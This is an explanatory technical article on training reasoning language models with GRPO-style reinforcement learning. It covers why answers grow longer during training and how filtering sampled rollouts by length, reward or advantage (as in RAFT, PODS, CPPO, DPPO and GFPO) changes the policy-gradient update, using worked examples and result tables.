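# Filtering sampled answers by length before policy-gradient updates in the training of reasoning models

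## How reasoning models learn from groups of sampled answers, and why the answers grow longer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. This training raises accuracy in mathematics and science, but it also tends to lengthen the answers, which makes the finished model slower and more expensive to use. One remedy is to sample more attempts than the update needs and keep only the shortest, or those with the most reward per unit of length. Whether this works depends on how the training turns scores into changes in the model.

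A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the problem and on everything written so far. The reasoning trace is the working that the model writes before its final answer, and for a competition problem it can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A *rollout* is one complete reasoning trace and final answer that the model samples for a problem during training. Because the sampling is random, two rollouts for the same problem can differ in method, length and result.

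### From scores to updates

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how good a rollout was. In mathematics, a program can compute it by extracting the final answer and comparing it with the known solution, commonly giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This check ignores the reasoning trace, so a rambling rollout of ten thousand tokens earns the same reward as a direct one if both reach the right answer.

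The update then follows a *policy gradient*. "Policy" is the field's word for the model as a source of actions, and here each action is a token. The training step moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})$ is the model's probability for token *t* of rollout *i*, given the problem *q* and the tokens before it. $A_i$ is the rollout's *advantage*, which measures how far its reward lies above or below a baseline. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that rollout, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero changes nothing. Subtracting a baseline makes the update less noisy without altering its expected direction, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

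The methods relevant here give every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the rollout was correct, the update therefore makes both the decisive line of algebra and the fifth re-check of that line more likely.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as a baseline. GRPO does without the second network. For each problem the model samples a group of *G* rollouts, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

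$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

DeepSeek set the group size *G* to 64. Later runs discussed below use 8 or 16.

If two rollouts in a group of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right rollout then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight is right, it gets +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. With four right and four wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1.

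If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the policy gradient, although the model spent computation on all eight. Groups that are entirely right become more common as the model improves, so the useful part of each batch shrinks. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for large-scale training from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses this with *dynamic sampling*, which discards every problem whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and continues sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. The researchers added this step last, after their other changes, and their model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 42 to 50 per cent. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions that the extra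 sampling takes more computation, but the DAPO team found that their run still reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling. Dynamic sampling drops whole problems, whereas a length filter drops individual rollouts within a problem.

Two safeguards keep the updates small. GRPO takes the first, the *clipped ratio*, from PPO. This ratio compares each token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that sampled the rollout. Once the ratio has moved past a set margin (often 20 per cent) in the intended direction, that token stops contributing to the update. The second safeguard, the *KL penalty*, is a term in the objective that discourages the trained model from moving far from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this training. According to Lambert, many reasoning runs now switch this penalty off. The DAPO team also did so.

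### Two ways of averaging the loss

Rollouts differ in length, so a developer has to choose how to combine the contributions of their tokens. Original GRPO averages within each rollout first and then across the group. DAPO adds up all the tokens in the group and divides once. If $S_i$ is the sum of the contributions of all the tokens in rollout *i*, and $n_i$ is that rollout's length in tokens, the rules are

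$$\text{per answer:}\quad \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{n_1}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{n_G}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{per token:}\quad \frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{n_1+\dots+n_G}$$

Suppose two of the wrong rollouts in the first example, each with an advantage of −0.58, are 2,000 and 10,000 tokens long. Per-answer averaging gives the two rollouts equal total weight, so each token in the longer one has a fifth of the weight of a token in the shorter one. Per-token averaging gives every token the same weight, so the longer rollout has five times the total weight of the shorter one.

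Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that dividing each answer's loss by its length makes answers grow. Each token in a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty, so training favours longer wrong answers over shorter ones. Among right answers, it favours the shorter ones. Liu and colleagues went back to the derivation of the policy gradient and found that it includes neither division by length nor division by the standard deviation. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both and divides by a constant.

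Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using high-school competition mathematics questions. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited that growth, and the model's wrong answers on the test benchmarks were substantially shorter. GRPO's flaw of dividing by answer length may also have affected earlier reports of growing answers, because all five open-source implementations of PPO that Liu and colleagues inspected had the same flaw.

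If the argument is right, wrong answers should drive much of the growth in length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers some support, as it found that a fine-tuning method that learned from both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than a version that learned only from right ones. The DAPO team switched to per-token averaging after noticing gibberish and repetition in their longest rollouts, which the per-answer rule hardly penalised. The switch raised their AIME score by only one point (41 to 42), but they found it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

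Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different distortion, related to difficulty, by giving lopsided groups more weight relative to evenly split ones than their raw rewards would. In the examples above, the sizes of the advantages add up to 5.3 for the group with one success in eight and 8 for the evenly split group, a ratio of 66 per cent. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4, a ratio of 44 per cent. The effect on a whole run may be modest. In a simplified simulation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent made up 17.0 per cent of the update under GRPO and 14.3 per cent under Dr. GRPO. Lambert also points out a drawback of removing the division, which is that the model may have most to learn from a problem with a single success among many failures.

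### Length inflation in Phi-4-reasoning-plus

*Length inflation* is growth in answer length during reinforcement learning beyond what the gain in accuracy seems to need. Much of the evidence on length filtering starts from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Microsoft built it by using GRPO to further train Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned from reasoning traces written by a stronger model. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a short run with eight rollouts per problem, 64 problems per step, and a final version taken after 90 steps.

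Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Sample More to Think Less*, report that answers in this training grew from about 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 steps. They also repeated the run, at twice the original learning rate, as the baseline for their own filtering method. On benchmarks the growth was smaller but still large:

| Benchmark | Mean length before GRPO | Mean length after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
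|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 10,900 | 14,800 | 64.2 | 72.4 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 10,100 | 13,300 | 72.2 | 77.7 |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 9,600 | 12,700 | 84.7 | 86.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 6,600 | 10,700 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10,300 | 13,900 | 57.7 | 56.7 |

In the two AIME rows, the clearly better results could justify the extra tokens. The last two rows show longer answers with little or no gain in accuracy. Although the training problems were all mathematical, answers to programming problems grew by 3,600 tokens while accuracy fell by a point, and answers to science questions grew by 4,100 tokens while accuracy rose by half a point.

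The Phi-4 team, by contrast, called the growth in length a desired effect because the model learns to do more computation before answering. They found that length and AIME score rose together during training, but a correlation within one training run doesn't show which of the added tokens helped. In their own evaluation, answers became about 1.5 times as long across the reasoning benchmarks, yet accuracy did not improve on calendar planning, logical satisfiability and two kinds of spatial puzzle.

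The bias that Dr. GRPO removes probably doesn't explain why the answers grew in this run. Shrivastava and colleagues state that the run already used per-token averaging, although the technical report gives the per-answer formula. Their statement is probably accurate, because five of the six also worked on the technical report, and their own paper gives the textbook GRPO formula too, while explaining that the code averaged per token, as the training library verl does by default. Some doubt remains because Liu and colleagues had listed verl's PPO code among the implementations that divided by answer length.

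Shrivastava and colleagues suggest a reason it did not help, assuming per-token averaging. That rule penalises long wrong answers more heavily, but it also reinforces long right answers more heavily. With the lengths used above, a right rollout of 10,000 tokens has five times the total weight of a right rollout of 2,000. A model that has already learned to write long step-by-step solutions will produce many long right answers, so the training reinforces its wordiness along with its correctness. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test this hypothesis in a separate training run. It is compatible with what Liu and colleagues saw, since their test started from a small base model without that earlier training in long solutions.

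The reward in this run also depended on length. A right answer scored 1.0 up to 25,600 tokens, then fell gradually to 0.5 at the limit of 31,744. A wrong answer scored −1.0 at zero length and rose to −0.5 at 3,702 tokens, because the developers wanted the model to work longer when it was failing. Two wrong answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens would score about −0.92 and −0.54. Plain GRPO ignores a group in which all eight rollouts are wrong, but under this reward, if some of them are shorter than 3,702 tokens, the scores differ and the update favours the longer failures. The Phi-4 team attributed the faster growth of wrong answers to this design. It can hardly explain all of the growth, though, because the score for a wrong answer is flat above 3,702 tokens and the average length went on to reach 14,000. The reward also did not discourage a failing rollout from running to the limit, since a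 truncated answer scored −0.5 too.

Answers often grow longer in this kind of training, but GRPO does not always lengthen them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank the answers to almost nothing, because the model could earn the reward with terse guesses. A richer reward on the same task, with its length penalty removed, made the answers grow until training became unstable. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) mentions runs in which length first rises and then falls, and adds that a tight length cap during training may shorten answers on its own. The starting model, the reward and the length cap all affect whether answers grow or shrink, so an explanation for one run may not apply to another.

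### Are longer answers worse answers?

Across all of a model's answers to a test, the longer ones are usually wrong more often. This would happen even if length did no harm, because harder problems lead to both longer answers and more failures. On AIME 2025, the models that Shrivastava and colleagues compared used about 4,000 tokens on the easiest quarter of the problems and more than 20,000 on the hardest.

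Comparing answers to the same problem avoids this. Shrivastava and colleagues sampled repeatedly from Phi-4-reasoning-plus on AIME 2025 and found that, in 72 per cent of the problems with both right and wrong answers, the longer answers were more likely to be wrong. If length and correctness were unrelated within a problem, the figure should be near 50 per cent. They also cite Hassid and colleagues, who found that QwQ-32B's shortest answers on two mathematics competitions beat randomly chosen ones by 2 per cent and used 31 per cent fewer tokens.

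AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 72 per cent rests on 30 comparisons at most. The figure also describes the finished model, after its answers had grown longer, so it cannot show whether extra length was already unhelpful at the start of training. Part of the link between length and error is mechanical, because a rollout that reaches the cap of roughly 31,000 tokens often stops before it has given an answer and then counts as wrong. Failure may also make answers longer, since a model that has not found the solution keeps trying. Cutting such an attempt short would save tokens but would not make the answer correct. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) found in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* that accuracy often peaks at an intermediate length, so the shortest answer is not necessarily the best.

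The Phi-4 team had seen a similar difference during training. The average length of right answers grew about as fast as that of the shortest quarter of all rollouts, while wrong answers grew faster and stayed close to the 75th percentile of length. The team suggested rejecting rollouts by length alone, especially those far above the median, to limit long and mostly wrong outputs. Shrivastava and colleagues based Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) on that kind of rejection.

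## What changes when a model is trained on only some of its sampled answers

Developers were discarding sampled answers, a practice called *rejection sampling*, well before anyone used it to make a model's answers shorter. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Patel (2025) describes sampling G answers to a prompt from the current model, ranking them, and fine-tuning the model on the best one or few. The effect of adding a length filter to the ranking step depends heavily on whether training then copies the kept answers or scores them against each other. The same kept answers can teach the model a great deal under one method and nothing under the other.

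### Copying the kept answers

In imitation, the model trains on its own kept answers as though a teacher had written them. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) works this way. In each round, the model samples several answers per problem, a checker discards the wrong ones, and training raises the probability of the rest. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares RAFT with STaR (2022), a similar method. STaR sampled one answer per problem, gave the model the solutions to difficult problems so that it could write reasoning that led to them, and restarted from the original model in every round.

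Imitation maximises the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(o\mid q)$ over the kept answers. Its gradient is the policy gradient with the advantage set to 1 for kept answers and 0 for discarded ones. So imitation reinforces every kept answer and never directly lowers any answer's probability.

This crude rule does surprisingly well. Xiong and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems, with four answers per problem, and averaged their accuracy over three benchmarks:

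| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ (RAFT with PPO's clipped ratio) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce (reward of +1 or −1, no baseline) | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej (Reinforce without uniform groups) | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models without learning from a single wrong answer.

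Fine-tuning a model on only its shortest correct answer to each problem can shorten its output. Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They sampled 16 answers to each training problem, kept the shortest correct one, left out problems with no correct answer, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Answers became about a tenth shorter, with little change in accuracy. On GSM8K (grade-school word problems), mean length fell from 242 to 214 tokens and accuracy from 78.1 to 77.1 per cent. On MATH (competition problems), mean length fell from 480 to 433 tokens and accuracy rose from 46.4 to 47.6 per cent.

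Sampling more answers shortens the kept ones only slowly. The shortest of N right answers sits, on average, at the 1/(N + 1) quantile of the model's lengths, which is about the 6th percentile for 16 right answers and the 0.4th for 256. Munkhbat and colleagues found that the kept answers shortened in proportion to the logarithm of N, so each further cut of the same size multiplies the number of samples needed. Prompting the model with eight terse, human-written solutions shortened its answers more than picking the shortest of 256 did. Their best combination put concise examples written by GPT-4o in the prompt and then picked the shortest right answer. It brought GSM8K answers down to 153 tokens at 75.9 per cent accuracy, and MATH answers to 364 tokens at 47.4 per cent.

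These answers run to a few hundred tokens, and the models had no training in long reasoning traces. The results show that models can already write shorter solutions than they usually do. They are much weaker evidence about reasoning models that normally write 10,000 tokens per answer.

### Scoring the kept answers against each other

GFPO retains GRPO's comparison but applies it to the kept rollouts alone, so the baseline is the average of the kept set.

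Suppose eight rollouts, ordered from shortest to longest, earn rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the filter keeps the four shortest. All four are right, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, whereas training it to imitate them would have reinforced all four.

The result also depends on whether filtering happens before or after the advantages are computed. If training computes advantages over all eight rollouts and then discards the long ones, the mean is 0.625, the standard deviation is 0.484, and each of the four short correct answers gets an advantage of +0.77. For this group, computing advantages first gives much the same result as imitation. Both orders are in use, so a description of a filter is incomplete if it doesn't specify the order.

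A smaller kept set is also more likely to be uniform. If each rollout is right with probability *p*, regardless of its length, the chance that *k* kept rollouts all earn the same reward is

$$p^k + (1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem nine times in ten, all the answers in a full group of 16 get the same score 19 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a kept set of eight and 66 per cent for a kept set of four. If shorter answers are right more often, keeping the shortest makes such uniform sets even more common on easy problems, but makes mixed sets more common on problems that the model mostly fails. When answers are scored after a shortest-k filter is applied, the model therefore learns least from the problems where it produces the most short right answers.

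### Which lengths survive the filter

The preference for brevity in a shortest-k filter has an exact form. Take one rollout and let *u* be its length quantile, meaning the share of the model's possible answers to this problem that are shorter. Each of the other G − 1 rollouts is shorter with probability *u*, independently of the rest. The filter keeps the rollout if at most k − 1 of the others are shorter, so

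$$P(\text{kept}\mid u) = P\big(\text{Binomial}(G-1,\,u)\le k-1\big) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{G-1}{j}u^j(1-u)^{G-1-j}$$

| Length quantile *u* | Keep 4 of 8 | Keep 8 of 16 | Keep 4 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93% | 98% | 46% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 7% | 2% | about 0.001% |

Keeping the shortest eight of 16 sampled answers comes close to a hard cut at the median length. Keeping four of eight makes the cut slightly less sharp, and keeping four of 16 moves it well into the shortest quarter. Averaged over all lengths, an answer's chance of being kept is always k/G, where k is the number kept and G is the number sampled.

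The formula does not include correctness, so a short wrong answer is as likely to be kept as a right one of the same length. The cutoff is a quantile that depends on the problem and the current model, so an answer of 15,000 tokens may be short enough to keep on a hard problem. If the model's answers get shorter during training, the cutoff falls too, so there is no set length at which the filter stops removing the longer answers.

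### Discarding answers without changing the expected update

Many methods discard rollouts only to save time and are meant to leave what the model learns unchanged. The simplest way to do this is to discard rollouts at random. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not All Rollouts are Useful* that training on k rollouts picked at random from G gives the same expected update as sampling only k.

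In *Learn from the Gap*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested random discarding on geometry problems with diagrams, using eight rollouts per problem. Plain GRPO averaged 51.3 per cent over four benchmarks. Discarding a quarter of the rollouts at random gave 51.8 per cent, discarding half gave 51.6, and discarding three quarters gave 50.1. Because discarding half at random caused no visible loss, random discarding is a useful control for a length filter. If a length filter drops half the group and accuracy holds up, that alone is weak evidence that it kept the more useful rollouts.

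A method can also discard some answers more often than others and correct for it afterwards. *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Dynamic Pruning Policy Optimization (DPPO). DPPO first computes advantages over the full group. It then removes, with a fixed probability, each rollout whose absolute advantage is no greater than the group's average, and keeps every rollout above that average.

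Let *d(o)* be the chance of discarding rollout *o*. The survivors follow the distribution

$$\tilde\pi(o) = \frac{(1-d(o))\,\pi(o)}{C},\qquad C=\sum_o (1-d(o))\,\pi(o)$$

where *C* is the overall share that survives. Without a correction, the rollouts that the method often discards would count for too little. DPPO therefore multiplies each survivor's contribution *g(o)* by C/(1 − d(o)), and the extra factors cancel:

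$$\sum_o \tilde\pi(o)\,\frac{C}{1-d(o)}\,g(o) = \sum_o \pi(o)\,g(o)$$

The right-hand side is the expected update with nothing discarded.

Suppose a group of eight rollouts has two right ones with an advantage of +1.73 and six wrong ones with an advantage of −0.58. The average absolute advantage is 0.87, so only the wrong rollouts can be removed. If each has a one-half chance of removal, three are typically removed. Five of the eight remain, so *C* is 0.625. Each right rollout gets a weight of 0.625, and each remaining wrong one gets 0.625/0.5, or 1.25. The total weights are 1.25 for the right rollouts and 3.75 for the wrong ones, the same 1:3 ratio as in the full group.

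The correction fails if *d(o)* reaches 1, because a rollout that is always filtered out can't be reweighted. The derivation also leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

Zhu and colleagues also discard whole problems before the model samples any answers to them, and apply a similar correction. With both discard rates at 90 per cent, training Qwen3-4B on MATH was 2.37 times as fast as with GRPO, and the model scored 80.2 per cent against GRPO's 77.0. Discarding only rollouts, at 50 per cent, made training just 1.24 times as fast, since the model still had to generate every rollout. The derivation does not predict the three-point gain in accuracy, because an update with the same expectation as GRPO's but more noise should match GRPO at best. The gain may come from another part of the set-up or from variation between runs.

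### Keeping the answers that differ most in reward

Other methods select rollouts so that the rewards in each update differ more. PODS (Policy Optimization with Down-Sampling), from Xu and colleagues, keeps the k rollouts whose rewards have the greatest variance. Checking every subset of a group of 64 is impractical, but they proved that some subset of greatest variance consists entirely of the highest and lowest rewards, which makes the search short.

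The proof works by swapping. Suppose the kept set has mean reward μ and includes a reward *r* at or below μ, while a lower reward *r′* lies outside it. Exchange the two and call the new mean μ′. The variance changes by

$$\frac{1}{k}\,(r'-r)\,\big[(r'+r)-(\mu'+\mu)\big]$$

The first difference is negative. The square bracket cannot be positive, because *r* and *r′* are both at or below the old mean, and the swap lowers the mean by only 1/k of the gap between them. Their product therefore cannot be negative, so the swap cannot reduce the variance. The same argument with the signs reversed covers rewards above the mean, and repeated swaps lead to a set containing only the highest and lowest rewards. A program then needs to try only the k + 1 ways of splitting the set between high and low rewards.

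With rewards of 0 and 1, the max-variance rule keeps k/2 right and k/2 wrong rollouts. If there are fewer than k/2 of one kind, it keeps all of those and fills the remaining places with the other kind. Suppose four of 64 rollouts are right and k is 16. The rule keeps all four and adds 12 wrong ones, whereas a random choice of 16 would miss all four right rollouts 31 per cent of the time, leaving no difference in reward to learn from. However, the rule distorts the success rate, which is 25 per cent in the kept set but about 6 per cent for the model itself. PODS computes advantages from the kept set, and Xu and colleagues found that this trained better than computing them from the full group before selection.

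The tests of PODS covered six set-ups, with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and chemistry problems. PODS reached 99 per cent of GRPO's best accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast as GRPO. It saves time because a graphics processor can generate many rollouts in parallel, whereas the update ran out of memory beyond 32 rollouts per processor in a timing test. On GSM8K, with one processor, results were best at around 64 rollouts per problem and got worse beyond 128.

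Xu and colleagues also tried keeping only the rollouts with the highest rewards, and found that this could significantly degrade performance. They attribute this to the lack of negative feedback. But RAFT also keeps only the highest-reward rollouts, and it performed nearly as well as GRPO. The difference is that RAFT trains the model to imitate the kept rollouts, while PODS computes advantages by comparing them with each other, so the advantages are all zero when the kept rollouts have the same reward. The rewards in these runs also included partial credit for formatting, so among correct answers the only difference in reward could come from a misplaced tag, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify that difference.

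The average answer length stayed fairly stable in most of these runs, although caps of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens left little room for growth. Selecting for contrast therefore does not fix length inflation by itself. But when rewards are only 0 or 1, correct rollouts are interchangeable under the max-variance rule, as are incorrect ones, so a developer could choose within each group by length without reducing contrast.

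Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CPPO*, use a related rule. Their method, Completion Pruning Policy Optimization, scores the full group and then keeps the k rollouts with the largest absolute advantages. Because the scoring comes first, even a single kept rollout has a usable advantage, which is impossible under PODS. They sampled 16 rollouts per problem and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH:

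| Rollouts kept of 16 | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Speed-up | MATH accuracy (%) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (GRPO) | 77.1 | 1.00 | 75.2 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 77.7 | 1.81 | 75.2 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 3.27 | 77.2 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 80.4 | 4.89 | 75.2 | 3.51 |
| 1 | 78.2 | 8.32 | 72.8 | 4.05 |

In the published conference version, Lin and colleagues report slightly lower maximum speed-ups of 7.98× on GSM8K and 3.48× on MATH. Discarding rollouts accounts for only part of the gain. On MATH, with eight rollouts kept, discarding the rest gave a 1.23× speed-up, and filling the freed memory with rollouts from additional problems raised it to 1.65×.

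When rewards are right-or-wrong, the rule keeps whichever outcome is rarer. With 16 rollouts and k = 2, it trains only on the two failures if 14 rollouts are right, and only on the two successes if two are right. This worked only slightly better than discarding rollouts at random. On GSM8K with half the rollouts kept, Lin and colleagues measured 77.7 per cent accuracy for their rule and 77.0 per cent for random discarding. Accuracy fell to 74.2 per cent when they instead discarded the rollouts with the largest absolute advantages.

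Later tests by other groups were less favourable. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with CPPO, and it averaged 31.6 per cent over six benchmarks, against 33.4 for GRPO. Yang and colleagues saw small gains with one model that reads images and a loss of 1.65 points with a newer one trained on GeoQA8K, a set of geometry questions. Both groups were presenting a rival method, so they had little incentive to tune CPPO well, but its accuracy gains do not seem to carry over reliably to other models.

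### Changing the objective on purpose

A shortest-k filter should change the expected update, because GRPO's own update lengthens the answers in runs with length inflation. DPPO's correction shows how large the change is. The corrective weight is the overall share *C* divided by the survival chance at a given length. For k = 8 and G = 16, *C* is one half and the survival chance is the binomial probability given earlier. The weight would be 0.5/0.983, or 0.51, for an answer at the 25th percentile of length, and 0.5/0.017, or about 29, for one at the 75th. Applying these weights would restore the full influence of long answers and defeat the purpose of the filter.

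Without the weights, the model trains almost as though it had never generated its longer answers. Training it to imitate its shortest correct answers makes short, correct answers more likely. When training compares answers instead, the filter removes both the reinforcement for long correct answers and the penalty for long wrong ones, so the filter's definition alone does not determine whether outputs get shorter.

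PODS and CPPO protect against weak contrast by using rewards to select answers, but a shortest-k filter loses this protection because it selects by length alone. It can discard the only right answer in a group because that answer is the longest, which leaves only wrong answers and no learning signal from the group.

### When every answer earns the same reward

Researchers disagree about what to do with uniform groups, in which the answers are all right or all wrong. Xiong and colleagues studied them by training the Llama model with Reinforce. Reinforce has no baseline, so it still learns from these groups. If all the answers are wrong, each gets a reward of −1, and the update makes them less likely. Removing the all-wrong groups raised the training reward more than any other single change, while removing the all-right groups helped little. Removing both, a variant they named Reinforce-Rej,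 kept the model's output more varied and reached about the same final accuracy as GRPO. Adding division by the standard deviation made almost no difference.

The researchers concluded that GRPO beats Reinforce mainly because it ignores groups in which every answer is wrong. This fits poorly with their own variant that subtracts the group's mean reward. That change also gives zero weight to any group whose answers all earn the same reward, including all-wrong groups, yet on its own it did not raise the reward, and it moved the model further from its starting point. There is reasonably good evidence that all-wrong groups harm plain Reinforce, but weaker support for the claim that this explains GRPO's lead.

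He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, propose repairing uniform groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward, instead of dropping them. In their GRPO runs, with eight rollouts per problem, 28 to 45 per cent of groups were uniform. Their method, AVSPO (Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization), adds invented reward values to a uniform group before computing its mean and standard deviation. These values have no text attached and serve only to shift the baseline. If all eight rollouts are right and the method adds a single reward of 0.5, the mean becomes 0.944 and the standard deviation 0.157, so each rollout gets an advantage of +0.35. If all eight are wrong and the method adds a reward of 0.1, each gets −0.35. Adding more invented values increases the size of these advantages.

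They compared the options on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with three runs each:

| Treatment of uniform groups | MATH accuracy (%) | Sampling cost relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Leave in (GRPO) | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Drop | 67.1 | 1.0 |
| Drop and sample replacements (DAPO) | 68.3 | 1.8 |
| Repair (AVSPO) | 74.1 | 1.0 |

Repair does best by a wide margin here, but this set-up is a doubtful basis for ranking methods because training made the model much worse at easy word problems. Its GSM8K score fell from 86.3 per cent before training to between 65.3 and 69.7 per cent afterwards, depending on the treatment. The gain from dropping uniform groups is also hard to interpret. GRPO learns nothing from these groups, so dropping them may simply make each step larger by averaging the update over fewer groups.

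The two teams also report conflicting results on groups in which every answer is wrong. Xiong and colleagues found that lowering the probability of every answer in such a group did harm. In one experiment, He and colleagues repaired only the all-wrong groups, which also lowers the probability of every answer in them, and accuracy on MATH rose from 58.6 to 63.2 per cent over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The difference may come from how strongly the probabilities were lowered or from the choice of model, but neither team tested this.

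With a length filter, repair would give each of the four short right answers kept in the earlier example a positive advantage, so a group that would otherwise be wasted would reinforce brevity. If the kept answers were short and wrong, repair would push the model away from them.

### Training only on successes and the loss of variety

RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO in final accuracy. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ learned faster over roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed sharply and fell behind. On both models, *entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. Progress slowed once entropy had settled at a low level.

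Sampling explains part of this. Raising the probability of sampled successes takes probability away from all other answers, including correct ones that the model did not sample. A solution method that appears in one answer out of ten is missing from 66 per cent of groups of four answers, so more common methods are reinforced far more often. Penalising a wrong answer instead frees probability for alternatives.

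Xiong and colleagues tested whether low entropy caused the slowdown by widening the Llama model's upper clipping margin from 20 to 28 per cent, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Entropy held steady, and RAFT++ did better late in training. This supports their explanation, although a wider margin also permits larger updates in general.

Discarding rollouts need not reduce variety. FastRL, a method by Yang and colleagues, compares rollouts that have the same advantage and drops those whose wording largely repeats one already kept. After training on the Geometry3K problem set, models trained with FastRL solved an average of 77.2 per cent of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 74.1 per cent for GRPO and 74.2 per cent for CPPO.

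A shortest-k filter keeps only the k shortest sampled answers to each problem. When a problem has both a short solution and a longer one that uses a different method, the filter tends to remove the longer one whether or not it is correct. The filter can favour short answers only while the model still writes answers of different lengths, and training on the filtered answers can eliminate that variety.

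## Keeping only the shortest answers

GFPO alters GRPO at one point, the calculation of the advantages. In its simplest version, which Shrivastava and colleagues call Shortest *k/G*, each problem in a training step goes through the following stages:

1. The current model samples G rollouts.
2. A program sorts them by length in tokens, and the k shortest form the kept set *S*.
3. The program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the rewards within *S*, ignoring the other rollouts.
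4. Each rollout in *S* gets an advantage relative to that mean, and every other rollout gets an advantage of zero.
5. The optimiser carries out an ordinary GRPO update with these advantages.

As a formula, with a mask $m_i$ that is 1 for a kept rollout and 0 for a discarded one, the advantage is

$$A_i = m_i\,\frac{R_i-\mu_S}{\sigma_S},\qquad \mu_S=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in S}R_j,\qquad \sigma_S=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in S}(R_j-\mu_S)^2}$$

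Suppose that the model samples eight rollouts, five of them right, and the filter keeps four:

| Length (tokens) | Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under GFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | +0.77 | +0.58 |
| 6,000 | 0 | −1.29 | −1.73 |
| 7,000 | 1 | +0.77 | +0.58 |
| 8,000 | 1 | +0.77 | +0.58 |
| 10,000 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 |
| 12,000 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 |
| 15,000 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 |

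The update no longer reinforces the two long right answers or penalizes the two long wrong ones. It penalizes the short wrong answer more heavily than before, because that answer is now the only wrong one among four.

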